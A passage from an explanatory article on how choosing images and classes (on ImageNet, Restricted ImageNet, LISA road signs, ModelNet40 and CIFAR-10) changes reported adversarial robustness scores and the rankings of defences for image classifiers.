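| VGG, 0.02 | 0% | 0.7% | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| ResNet, 0.01 | 0% | 5.9% | 99.8% | 93.9% |

ResNet's 99.8% accuracy is not very informative, because the team selected images that had survived this attack on ResNet. VGG's results are more informative because VGG was not used to select the images. A paper that tested BaRT only on the robust set could report 55.4% accuracy under attack at the smaller budget, which would make BaRT look like a useful defence. But VGG scored 54.3% on the same images without any defence. BaRT added only 1.1 points on both sets, and the rest of the apparent gain comes from the choice of images.

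At the larger budget, BaRT added 7.5 points on the robust set and 0.7 on the other set. This supports the paper's claim that robust images are also "defence-friendly", meaning a defence restores their correct labels more easily.

Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain why the attack succeeded more often on the non-robust set. Undefended VGG classified 68.7% of that set correctly before the attack, and PGD at the smaller budget caused it to misclassify all of those images. On the robust set, PGD succeeded on between 40% and 45% of the correctly classified images, depending on which of the paper's two figures for VGG's clean accuracy is used (89.8% or 99.2%).

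These sets show how much deliberately selecting extreme images can change a result, but not how much image selection has changed published results. The robust images make up less than 2% of the photographs collected, so an ordinary random draw would not consist mainly of them. Pestana and colleagues also tested three random sets of 5,000 ImageNet images, and the results again agreed closely, with VGG's accuracy under the same PGD attack at 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.7%.

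Pestana and colleagues treat correctly classified images as easier to defend, and say that some defence papers have used hand-picked ones to report accuracies near 100%. Their experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because it compares random photographs with images that passed both the three-model filter and the attack. They report no separate result for the 434,337 images that passed the filter alone. A fair test would compare a defence's performance on those images with its performance on images that a single model initially classified correctly.

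Selecting images can also remove whole classes unintentionally. The 15,554 robust photographs cover only 604 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and half of those classes have seven images or fewer. A success rate on this set would not reflect the other 396 classes at all.

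## How classes are dropped, with three benchmarks as cases

Filtering individual images can accidentally remove every image in a class, but many studies drop whole classes deliberately. They then report results on "a subset" of the benchmark, a phrase that papers use for four operations. These differ in the images tested, the model attacked and the model's label space, which is the set of classes it can choose from.

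| Operation | Images in the test | Answers the model can give | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on fewer classes | Kept classes only | All the original classes | The original |
| Masking answers | Kept classes only | Kept classes only | The original, with some of its scores ignored |
| Retraining | Kept classes only | Kept classes only | A new one, trained on the kept classes |
| Merging | All the classes in the groups | One answer per group of similar classes | The original or a new one |

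A study can combine several of these methods. "We use ten classes" could mean testing on fewer classes, masking or retraining, so readers can't tell from it which wrong answers were possible.

### One error under different operations

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. It gives one photograph of a cat probabilities of 70% for "cat", 25% for "dog" and 5% for "truck". An attack changes these to 40%, 55% and 5%, so the model now answers "dog".

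If the researcher removes the dog photographs from the test but doesn't change the model, the model can still answer "dog" for the altered cat, which counts as an error. If she also masks "dog", she ignores its score and takes the highest of the others, which gives the correct answer, "cat" (40%, against 5% for "truck"). If she instead merges cats and dogs into a single class, "pet", the answer "dog" counts as correct.

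To see the effect on a whole test, suppose there are 100 photographs of each class and dogs are the weakest class.

| Photographs | Answers before the attack | Answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cats | 80 cat, 18 dog, 2 truck | 40 cat, 50 dog, 10 truck |
| 100 dogs | 70 dog, 28 cat, 2 truck | 30 dog, 56 cat, 14 truck |
| 100 trucks | 98 truck, 2 cat | 90 truck, 10 cat |

Assume that the attack never corrects a wrong answer, and that every cat photograph labelled "dog" becomes "cat" once "dog" is unavailable. The same model and the same altered photographs then give these results:

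| What the researcher does | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests everything | 82.7% | 53.3% | 35.5% |
| Tests only cats and trucks | 89.0% | 65.0% | 27.0% |
| Tests only cats and trucks, and masks "dog" | 98.0% | 90.0% | 8.2% |
| Merges cats and dogs | 98.0% | 88.7% | 9.5% |

In this example, removing the photographs of dogs, the weak class, raises robust accuracy by about 12 points, and removing "dog" as an answer raises it by another 25. Most of the improvement comes because the model can no longer mislabel cats as dogs.

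Masking or merging classes also changes the accuracy a model can get by guessing. A model that picks at random among three classes is right a third of the time, which rises to half when "dog" is masked. After merging, a model that always predicts "pet" scores 67%, because 200 of the 300 photographs show pets.

### Rerunning the attack and retraining the model

The masked result above is flawed because the attack didn't account for the mask. PGD raises the model's loss, which for most classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the cat photograph, the attack raised the loss from 0.36 to 0.92. If the researcher masks "dog" and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 100%, "cat" falls only from 93% to 89%, and the loss rises from 0.07 to 0.12. The attack used its perturbation budget to push the model towards "dog", which the mask removes.

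An attack on the masked model would push the prediction towards "truck" and might succeed. A study that computes its adversarial examples before masking answers can therefore overestimate robust accuracy. Merging classes after computing the examples can cause the same problem, because an attacker who knows the groups would aim for a class outside the correct group.

Merging also needs a rule for combining scores. Suppose the model gives a dog photograph 40% for "truck", 35% for "cat" and 25% for "dog". Taking the top class and looking up its group gives "truck", but adding the probabilities within each group first gives "pet", with 60%.

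The table isn't enough to work out the results of retraining. Like the masked model, a new model trained only on cats and trucks can't mistake a cat for a dog, but it has different parameters. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers use any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns that people can't see. Patterns that separate cats from trucks still help when training on the two classes, but those that only separate cats from dogs don't. The new model could be easier or harder to fool than the old one, and only a new attack would show which.

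### How often errors go to a similar class

The cat-to-dog error is typical of at least one kind of attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* examined 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred between the same seven models that Ozbulak and colleagues used in their study of source images. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong answer was one of the five classes that the target model had ranked highest for the unaltered source image. The correct class always ranked first, so four wrong classes account for this share, and the second- and third-ranked classes alone account for 59.6% of cases. If the attacks had moved images to a random wrong class, the four classes together would have received about 0.4% of them (4 in 999).

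The study also sorted the errors by meaning, using the hierarchy of word meanings that ImageNet uses to organise its classes. The table shows, for six groups of animals, how often adversarial examples were misclassified as another class in the same group. The last column shows the share expected if the wrong answers were random.

| Group | ImageNet classes | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected from random errors |
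|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Errors are more likely to stay within a larger group, but the last column shows that size explains only a small part of the pattern. Merging all canines into one class would turn 84.6% of the successful transfers on canine photographs into correct answers.

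That figure comes from attacks that targeted random wrong classes and ignored the groups. An attack designed for merged classes would lose less. The study also found that errors stayed within their group less often for manufactured objects than for living things, so the canine figure is a poor guide to a benchmark of road signs or furniture.

The paper questions whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. Whether two classes belong together depends on how people will use the classifier. Two speed-limit signs look more alike than many dog breeds do, but a car that confuses them may drive at the wrong speed.

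### Restricted ImageNet

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used Restricted ImageNet in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to study whether making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy. They grouped some ImageNet classes into animal "superclasses" and dropped the rest. The class ranges they list cover 203 of the 1,000 classes. They then trained and tested a ResNet-50 network only on images from those classes.

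| Superclass | ImageNet classes | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 118 | 58.1% |
| Bird | 21 | 10.3% |
| Insect | 20 | 9.9% |
| Primate | 18 | 8.9% |
| Fish | 9 | 4.4% |
| Cat | 5 | 2.5% |
| Turtle | 5 | 2.5% |
| Crab | 4 | 2.0% |
| Frog | 3 | 1.5% |

The paper's September 2019 revision mentions eight superclasses in the text but lists these nine in a table. Ilyas and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, reprint the table and count nine, so "eight" is probably a mistake.

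Tsipras and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. ImageNet is a hard classification problem even without an attack, which makes adversarial training much harder, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers already take a lot of compute to train. Ilyas and colleagues repeat both reasons. They run seven steps of PGD on the training images before each update of the network. Each step needs its own gradient, so an update takes about eight gradient computations instead of the usual one.

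Neither paper says that it chose these animals because a network recognised them well. The restriction still makes the task much easier, because mistaking a beagle for a basset hound doesn't count as an error. Many transferred adversarial examples of canines are misclassified as other canines, so many of the successes an attack would have on the full ImageNet can't occur here.

The superclasses also differ greatly in size. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a test on all the images in these ranges would include 5,900 dogs among 10,150 images. A network that always answered "dog" would score 58%, even under attack, whereas the guessing level calculated from the number of superclasses alone would be 11%.

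Two robust accuracies on Restricted ImageNet may also come from attacks of quite different strength. Tsipras and colleagues use two kinds of budget on this dataset. One limits the change to each pixel to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 pixel levels, whereas they allow 4 levels on CIFAR-10. The other limits the overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to 1. Ilyas and colleagues set this second kind of budget to 3.

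In one experiment, Tsipras and colleagues cut MNIST down further, to fives and sevens, which a linear classifier has to tell apart. This matches the two-class problem in their mathematical analysis, so another reason to drop classes may be to test a theory in the setting it describes.

### LISA

LISA contains 7,855 labelled road signs of 47 types, some of them very rare. There are 1,821 stop signs but only 5 signs of the type "thruMergeLeft". If a researcher puts 80% of the images into training, that type has four training images and one test image, so test accuracy on that type can only be 0% or 100%.

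In an influential attack study on LISA, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Three later papers also test attacks or defences on LISA: *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019), *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022). All four papers drop sign types, but no two keep the same number.

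| Paper | Types kept | Stated reason | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 17 | Uneven class sizes; they kept the types with the most training examples | 91% |
| Wu and colleagues | 16 | Uneven class sizes and extreme blur; they kept the "best quality" signs | 98.69% |
| Yang and colleagues | 26 | Uneven class sizes; they kept types with more than 40 images | 94.1% for the network they attack, 98% for a second network that guides the attack |
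| Khan and colleagues | 18 | Too little data for some types | 98% without the defence, 99% with it |

Other work keeps the 16 most common types, and a study from 2025 describes all 47.

All four papers in the table trained their classifiers only on the sign types they kept. A classifier for all 47 types would have 21 to 31 more classes that an attack could push it towards. The choice of types also limits which targeted attacks are possible. For example, Yang and colleagues try to make a classifier read a pedestrian-crossing sign as a 65 mph speed limit, which requires both types to be in the subset.

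#### How much of the dataset each rule removes

The 21 types that Yang and colleagues dropped, out of 47, account for only 350 of the 7,855 signs (4.5%). If a classifier for all 47 types got all of those rare signs wrong and matched their network on the rest, its clean accuracy would be about 90%, compared with their network's 94.1%. Averaged over the 47 types, its accuracy would be about 52%, assuming it was equally accurate on each of the 26 common types. Dropping rare classes can therefore have little effect on overall accuracy while removing nearly half the rows of a class-by-class table.

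Wu and colleagues kept 16 sign types with 4,657 training and validation images, about 59% of the signs in the full dataset, compared with 96% for the 26 types kept by Yang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues say they selected a subset to be consistent with Eykholt and colleagues, but they kept one type fewer than Eykholt's 17 and added image quality as a criterion.

They also used the same network architecture as the earlier paper, and their clean accuracy was 98.69%, compared with 91% in that paper. Sharper images may explain part of this gap, but the two papers also trained their networks separately and measured accuracy on different images. The published figures don't show how much of the gap came from the choice of signs.

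#### Testing a single class

Wu and colleagues used only 40 stop signs for their main test of attacks on road signs. This makes sense for an attack that puts stickers on stop signs, but it leaves few images. The longest attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 100% to 25%, or 10 of the 40 signs. If we treat the 40 signs as a random sample, the earlier formula gives a margin of error of about 13 points for the 25% figure.

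Their defence trains the network on images partly covered by an adversarial rectangle. In the strongest version they tested, the defended network still recognised all 40 stop signs before the attack, and 90.5% of them in the longest attack. But its clean accuracy on the validation images of all 16 types was 92.51%, 6.2 points below the undefended network's. Wu and colleagues report both figures in an appendix, so readers can see a drop in clean accuracy that doesn't appear on the stop signs.

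The choice of signs also matters for the defence of Khan and colleagues, which partly relies on text recognition to read the words on a sign, such as "STOP", and check them against the classifier's answer. They point out that this doesn't work for signs without text. The defence raised accuracy under PGD from 8% to 87%, but this result partly depends on how many of the tested signs have words. Stop signs have a word and are very common, so a rule that keeps the sign types with the most data keeps signs that suit the defence, even though the rule has nothing to do with text.

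#### Masking and merging on real signs

Eykholt and colleagues also altered a right-turn warning sign to make the classifier label it a stop sign. They photographed the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The classifier labelled it "stop" 11 times, "added lane" 3 times and "yield" once, so the targeted success rate was 73.3%, though all 15 labels were wrong. The classifier had classified the unaltered signs correctly every time.

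"Added lane" is another warning sign, and Eykholt and colleagues suggest that the two types of sign look similar enough for a small change to confuse the classifier. Merging them into one class would turn 3 of the 15 errors into correct answers and lower the error rate from 100% to 80%.

If she masked "added lane" instead, all 15 answers would still be wrong. The paper lists the classifier's second choice for each photograph, and in these three cases it was "stop" twice and "speed limit 45" once. The targeted success rate would therefore rise to 13 out of 15, or 86.7%. Masking removed the error in the cat example because the correct class was the next choice after the masked one. When the next choice is also wrong, masking leaves the error in place and can even make a targeted attack look stronger.

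A study can also change what a class contains without dropping it. Eykholt and colleagues ran a second set of tests on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs in 43 classes. They had no German stop signs for their physical experiments, so they replaced the dataset's stop-sign photographs with American ones from LISA. The number of classes stayed the same, and readers can learn of the change only from the paper's description of the data.

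### ModelNet40

In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), Xiang, Qi and Li trained their model on all 40 ModelNet40 categories but attacked only 250 objects from the ten largest. They tested fewer classes but left the label space unchanged, so the model could still classify an altered chair as any of the other 39 categories, including the 30 from which they attacked nothing. Other researchers can identify the ten categories by counting the objects in each.

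Later papers that cite this set-up also require the objects to be well classified. This second selection doesn't follow from choosing the ten largest categories, because it depends on the model, while category size is a property of the dataset.

The extra condition matters most for papers that report error or accuracy under attack. If a model classifies 150 of the 250 objects correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 75 of those, keeping only those 150 objects lowers the error under attack from 70% to 50%, while the attack success rate stays at 50%.

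"Well classified" could also refer to every object the model gets right, only objects it classifies with high confidence, or only categories with high average accuracy. Keeping only high-confidence objects could make attacks look weaker, since attacks on ImageNet images with a clear top class were much harder to transfer.

Another study used 16 ModelNet40 categories, hand-picked for their distinct shapes. Such a choice removes easily confused pairs, such as vases and flower pots. If the model can still output all 40 labels, an attack can make it label a vase as a flower pot even though the test contains no flower pots. If the researchers retrain the model on the 16 categories, that error is impossible. Researchers could reasonably disagree about which shapes are distinct, so the paper has to name the categories.

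### The reasons that papers give

The reasons in these three cases fall into six groups, which differ in what a researcher has to know before applying them.

| Reason | Where it appears | What a researcher needs to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | LISA subsets with 17, 18 and 26 types; the ten largest ModelNet40 categories | The number of images or objects in each class |
| Quality | The 16 LISA types of Wu and colleagues | A judgement about the photographs |
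| Distinctness | The 16 hand-picked ModelNet40 shapes | A judgement about which classes look alike |
| Cost | Restricted ImageNet | An estimate of training time |
| Convention | Wu and colleagues on LISA; later ModelNet40 papers | The class list of an earlier paper |
| Model performance | "Well classified" ModelNet40 objects | The model's answers on unaltered inputs |

Both Restricted ImageNet papers mention the difficulty of the learning problem, a reason that falls between cost and model performance. Researchers who restrict a dataset because it is hard expect low accuracy on the full version, but they make that choice before training the model they will test.

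Convention isn't an independent reason for dropping classes, since there must have been a reason for the earlier paper's choice. Copying a rule can also change it, as happened when 17 LISA sign types became 16 and when the ModelNet40 objects had to be well classified.

Only one of the six rules, model performance, requires running the model, but the others may remove many of the same classes. A rare road sign has few training examples, a blurred one is hard to read, and a vase is easy to mistake for a flower pot. Any of these rules can therefore raise clean accuracy, even if the researchers never looked at accuracy by class.

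Having few images of a class can cause two separate problems. Khan and colleagues say that some sign types have too few images for training and testing a classifier. With too few training images, the model may never learn the class. With too few test images, the study can't measure the model's accuracy on that class precisely. If the only problem is too few test images, the study doesn't need to change the label space. It can still train on the rare classes and keep them as possible answers, without reporting separate results for them.

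## How the choice of classes changes scores and rankings

Dropping classes changes a model's robust accuracy only if the model is more robust on some classes than on others. On common image benchmarks, the differences between classes are large, even when every class has the same number of training images. Studies from 2020 and 2021 first measured these differences, and work from 2024 to 2026 finds largely the same weak classes in newer models.

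### The first class-by-class measurements

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured class-wise robustness (robust accuracy computed separately for each true class) on six benchmarks. The table shows the gap between the best and worst class on the four benchmarks with ten classes.

| Benchmark | Gap in clean accuracy, ordinary training | Gap in accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
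|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 points | 6.0 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.5 points | 37.1 points |
| STL-10 | 36.1 points | 51.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 points | 52.8 points |

The two columns differ in both the training and the test, so they don't show which of these widens the gap. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, report figures that separate the two effects. They trained the same CIFAR-10 network once in the ordinary way and once adversarially, then attacked both versions with PGD at a budget of 8/255. They list the two classes with the lowest clean error under ordinary training and the two with the highest. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's error rates.

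| Class | C, ordinary training | C, adversarial training | R, adversarial training | Accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 28.2 points | 30.0% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 34.4 points | 36.8% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 39.5 points | 54.0% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 47.9 points | 73.5% |
| All ten classes | about 93% | 84.5% | 43.6% | 40.9 points | 48.4% |

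Adversarial training cost the network 4.3 points of clean accuracy on cars and 23.5 points on cats. The gap between these two classes therefore tripled on unaltered images, from 9.5 to 28.7 points. (The paper gives three slightly different values for the clean error on cats, between 32.8% and 34.8%. The table uses the last.)

A selection rule based on clean accuracy can therefore choose different classes for different networks. A rule that keeps classes with at least 80% clean accuracy would keep all ten for the ordinary network but drop at least cats and dogs for the defended one. A researcher who applied it to each network separately would then compare the two on different sets of photographs.

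In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether different networks have the same weak classes. They wrote their protocol before running the main experiments. For each network, they subtracted its average accuracy from its accuracy on each class, then compared the resulting lists by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if two networks deviate from their averages on the same classes and in the same proportions, and close to 0 if their deviations are unrelated.

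Every pair of architectures had a similarity above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or another training setting made almost no difference (similarity above 0.97). Similarity was lower on digits, at 0.64 between two small networks on MNIST, where the classes differ little. Benz and colleagues concluded that the weak classes come mainly from the dataset.

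These comparisons use accuracy without an attack, but Tian and colleagues found the same consistency under attack. They tested four defences against five attacks on CIFAR-10, and in all 20 combinations cat was the weakest class and automobile the strongest. A researcher can therefore predict from published results alone which CIFAR-10 classes will lower a score.

### Why some classes are weak

The choice of classes affects scores partly because some classes look alike. Tian and colleagues tested a defended network on the 1,000 cat photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. It labelled 710 correctly before the attack and 262 under attack. Under attack, it labelled 254 of the cats as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer and only 16 as automobiles.

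They also removed one class at a time from the training data and trained a new network. The original network had labelled 200 altered cat images as dogs. After they removed dogs and retrained, the new network classified 119 of those 200 cats correctly under attack. So a study that drops dogs and retrains could gain up to 12 points of robust accuracy on cats, in addition to the gain from no longer testing on dogs. The gain on cats could be smaller, because the new network may misclassify some attacked cats that the original classified correctly.

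Similarity alone doesn't explain why adversarial training widens the gap on unaltered images. Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple mathematical model, in which a linear classifier separates two classes with normally distributed data. One class is more spread out than the other, which makes it harder to classify.

Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement x and needs a cut-off between an easy class and a hard class. The easy class has values around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has values around +2 with a standard deviation of 2.

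- With no attacker, the best cut-off is −0.34. It misclassifies 4.9% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.
- An attacker who can shift x by 0.5 moves each example towards the other class. At the old cut-off, the errors rise to 12.3% for the easy class and 17.9% for the hard class.
- The easy class loses more because its examples are packed more tightly near the cut-off. Moving the cut-off towards the hard class therefore prevents more errors than it causes, and the best position under attack is −0.08.
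- On unaltered data, the new cut-off misclassifies 2.8% of the easy class and 14.9% of the hard class.

Xu and colleagues prove that in their linear model, when one class is more spread out than the other, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on that harder class and raises it on the easier one. The proof requires the attacker's budget to be smaller than the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them. Real networks are not linear, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on cars and ships too. The model explains why cats lose more accuracy than cars, but not why every listed class loses some.

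### The same classes in newer work

The pattern seen in the 2021 models has persisted. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, still name cat and deer as the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes. Their adversarially trained network scored 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats under 20 steps of PGD. Under AutoAttack, its class scores cluster near 60% and 23%, so hardly any class scores close to the average of 47.0%.

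Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored 17 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard without attacking them. For each image, they subtracted the probability of the strongest wrong class from that of the correct class, counted a negative result as zero, and multiplied by about 1.25. The result is a lower bound on the size of the change an attacker would need. Cat had the lowest average score in 13 of the models and dog in the other four. Their table of class scores also shows that bird, cat, deer and dog were the four lowest classes in all 17 models, which the text doesn't mention.

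Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. The absolute gaps are larger, but so are the scores. Relative to the average score, the most robust models have less inequality between classes than most of the others. The Gini coefficient, which measures this relative inequality, is 0.11 to 0.14 for the five models with the highest average scores and reaches 0.33 among the others.

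*Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2024) tested six defended models and found a partly different set of weak classes. Clean accuracy was lowest on bird, deer and dog, and under PGD the models gave the fewest correct answers on deer. Cat was the label that the models most often gave wrongly to photographs of other classes, so dropping only the cat photographs wouldn't remove those errors.

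### CIFAR-10 scores on six classes instead of ten

Tian and colleagues published accuracy under PGD for every CIFAR-10 class, so anyone can calculate what their defences would have scored on part of the benchmark. They used one large network architecture, 20 steps of PGD and a budget of about 8/255. The four defences are:

- standard adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues proposed it;
- TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's answers to the original and the altered image;
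- MART, which gives extra weight to training images that the model misclassifies;
- HE (hypersphere embedding), which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length.

| Class | Standard | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
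| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| All ten classes, as published | 52.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| Without bird, cat, deer and dog | 63.7% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 72.1% |

The last row is calculated from the published figures, not from a new experiment. The networks, altered images and label space are unchanged, so the figures don't apply to masking or retraining.

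Leaving out four classes raises the robust accuracy of every defence by 11 to 12 points. For standard adversarial training, the four missing classes are the weakest, so its score of 63.7% is the highest among the 210 possible choices of six classes out of ten. Keeping only the six animal classes gives the lowest score, 42.8%, for the same network under the same attack.

Most choices have a smaller effect. Random draws of six classes give scores with a standard deviation of 4.1 points around the ten-class average. The extreme scores come from selection rules that happen to separate animals from vehicles, or weak classes from strong ones.

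The effect of dropping weak classes also depends on the type of attack. In the transfer attack that Tian and colleagues ran, the same network scored 80.2% on all ten classes and would score 85.9% without the four weak ones. This gain of 5.7 points is about half the gain under white-box PGD.

These are networks from 2021. A model with a higher robust accuracy would have less room to gain from losing its weak classes.

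### When the ranking changes

Leaving out hard classes can raise every defence's score without changing which one leads. MART leads TRADES by 58.2% to 56.3% on all ten classes, and by 70.2% to 68.7% without bird, cat, deer and dog. MART stays ahead because both defences are weak on the same classes. TRADES scores 51 points higher on automobiles than on cats, but its difference from MART varies much less, from 3.3 points ahead on airplanes to 7.3 points behind on birds.

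TRADES overtakes MART only when the classes on which MART does best are removed. Without bird, cat, frog and ship, TRADES leads by 60.9% to 60.1%. It is hard to think of a neutral rule that would remove frog and ship but keep dog and deer. TRADES leads in only 6 of the 210 six-class subsets. It never leads when one or two classes are removed, and it leads in only one of the 120 subsets with three removed, by 0.03 points.

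Among the other pairs of defences, only HE and MART change order, when HE falls behind MART in one of the 210 six-class subsets. The four defences therefore keep their published order in 203 subsets.

The 17 leaderboard models of Shah and colleagues give the same result on a larger scale. Dropping bird, cat, deer and dog raises the best model's score from 0.526 to 0.597 and the worst model's from 0.086 to 0.106, but the order of all 17 models stays the same.

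#### A closer contest

Rankings are less secure when the defences have similar scores. Tian and colleagues also developed a stronger attack, Temperature-PGD, which multiplies the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This can give the attack a clearer direction when the model's confidence is low. They tried several constants and reported the best result for each defence. The second column of figures is again calculated from their class scores.

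| Defence | All ten classes, Temperature-PGD | Without bird, cat, deer and dog |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.6% | 67.4% |
| MART | 54.3% | 67.8% |
| Standard | 51.8% | 63.6% |
| HE | 50.4% | 64.8% |

Here, dropping the four weakest classes, the most obvious selection, reverses two comparisons. MART overtakes TRADES, and HE overtakes standard adversarial training. TRADES leads MART in 124 of the 210 six-class subsets, trails in 84 and ties in two. A lead of nearly 2 points under ordinary PGD held for almost any choice of six classes, but a lead of 0.3 points depends heavily on which classes are chosen.

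Some of this is noise. With 6,000 test images, each score near 67% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the gap between MART and TRADES. Both networks were tested on the same images, so the uncertainty about their difference may be smaller, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

Changing the attack had a larger effect than most choices of classes. HE ranked first of the four under ordinary PGD and last under Temperature-PGD. A study that uses a weak attack can get the ranking wrong even if it uses all ten classes.

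Dropping classes can also understate the difference between two attacks. Against MART, Temperature-PGD lowers accuracy by 3.9 points more than PGD does across all ten classes. The difference is 6.2 points on the four weak classes and 2.4 on the six strong ones. Testing only on the strong classes would make Temperature-PGD's improvement over PGD look about 40% smaller.

### The average against the weakest class

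Some researchers train models to do better on weak classes, and report the robust accuracy of the weakest class next to the average. The method that scores highest on one measure often doesn't score highest on the other. The table shows three of the methods that Zhi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Their own method, CODAT, gives more weight during training to classes with larger errors. The last column is calculated from the first two.

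| Method | Average of ten classes | Weakest class | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 18.8% | 50.1% |
| TRADES | 49.5% | 24.5% | 52.3% |
| CODAT | 46.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% |

TRADES has the highest average score, while CODAT has the highest score on the weakest class. Dropping that class increases TRADES's average lead over CODAT from about 3 points to about 4, because CODAT improves most on that class. A study that drops weak classes therefore can't fairly assess a method designed to protect them.

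Measuring weakest-class accuracy precisely takes many test images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 per class, which puts the margin of error for a class with accuracy near 25% at under 3 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 per class. On that benchmark, Zhi and colleagues report a weakest-class accuracy under AutoAttack of 2% for CODAT and 1% for standard training, a difference of one image.

The lowest of many uncertain scores also tends to be too low. If a model had a true robust accuracy of 25% on each of 100 classes, with 100 test images each, the lowest measured score would typically be about 14% by chance. For this reason, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the average of the worst 10% of classes on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 50 test images per class. Similarly, when researchers drop the classes with the lowest measured accuracy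 and each class has few test images, some of the dropped classes will have scored low only by chance.

### Whom the selection favours

Dropping weak classes can make a model look more robust and an attack look weaker, but the effect depends on which figure the study reports and on how the attack performs in those classes.

Suppose a benchmark has ten classes of equal size, and a model has a clean accuracy of 95% on the five strong classes and 60% on the five weak ones. The table compares a test on all ten classes with a test on the strong classes alone, for three attacks.

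| Attack | Classes tested | C | R | Accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: leaves R at 60% on strong and 20% on weak classes | All ten | 77.5% | 40% | 37.5 points | 48.4% |
| | Strong five | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 36.8% |
| 2: leaves R at 60% on strong and 30% on weak classes | All ten | 77.5% | 45% | 32.5 points | 41.9% |
| | Strong five | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 36.8% |
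| 3: reduces R to zero everywhere | All ten | 77.5% | 0% | 77.5 points | 100% |
| | Strong five | 95% | 0% | 95 points | 100% |

With attack 1, dropping the weak classes makes the model look more robust by every measure. Researchers who drop them to test an attack therefore make the attack look weaker than it is.

With attack 2, the selection lowers the success rate from 41.9% to 36.8%, which favours the defender, but raises the accuracy drop from 32.5 to 35 points, which favours the attacker. Two papers could therefore make the same selection and draw opposite conclusions about its effect because they report different metrics.

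The selection increases the accuracy drop under attack 3 by 17.5 points, which makes the attack look more damaging, although it was already making every answer wrong. The success rate and the error under attack both stay at 100%, so the selection doesn't make the attack look stronger in a paper that reports either of these.

This happens because the two measures weight the classes differently. If a class has clean accuracy C and attack success rate s, its accuracy drop is C × s. Removing a class raises the average drop if its C × s is below the average, and lowers the overall success rate if its s is above the overall rate. In the example, the weak classes have a smaller drop than the strong ones whenever their s is below 35/60, or about 58%. Their s is 67% with attack 1 and 50% with attack 2.

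The example assumes that all classes have the same number of images, that the attack and the label space stay the same, and that the attack succeeds at least as often in the weak classes as in the strong ones. If it succeeded less often in the weak classes, removing them would raise its overall success rate too.

Xu and colleagues' defended network gives a real case, calculated from their class errors:

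| Classes tested | C | R | Accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 84.5% | 43.6% | 40.9 points | 48.4% |
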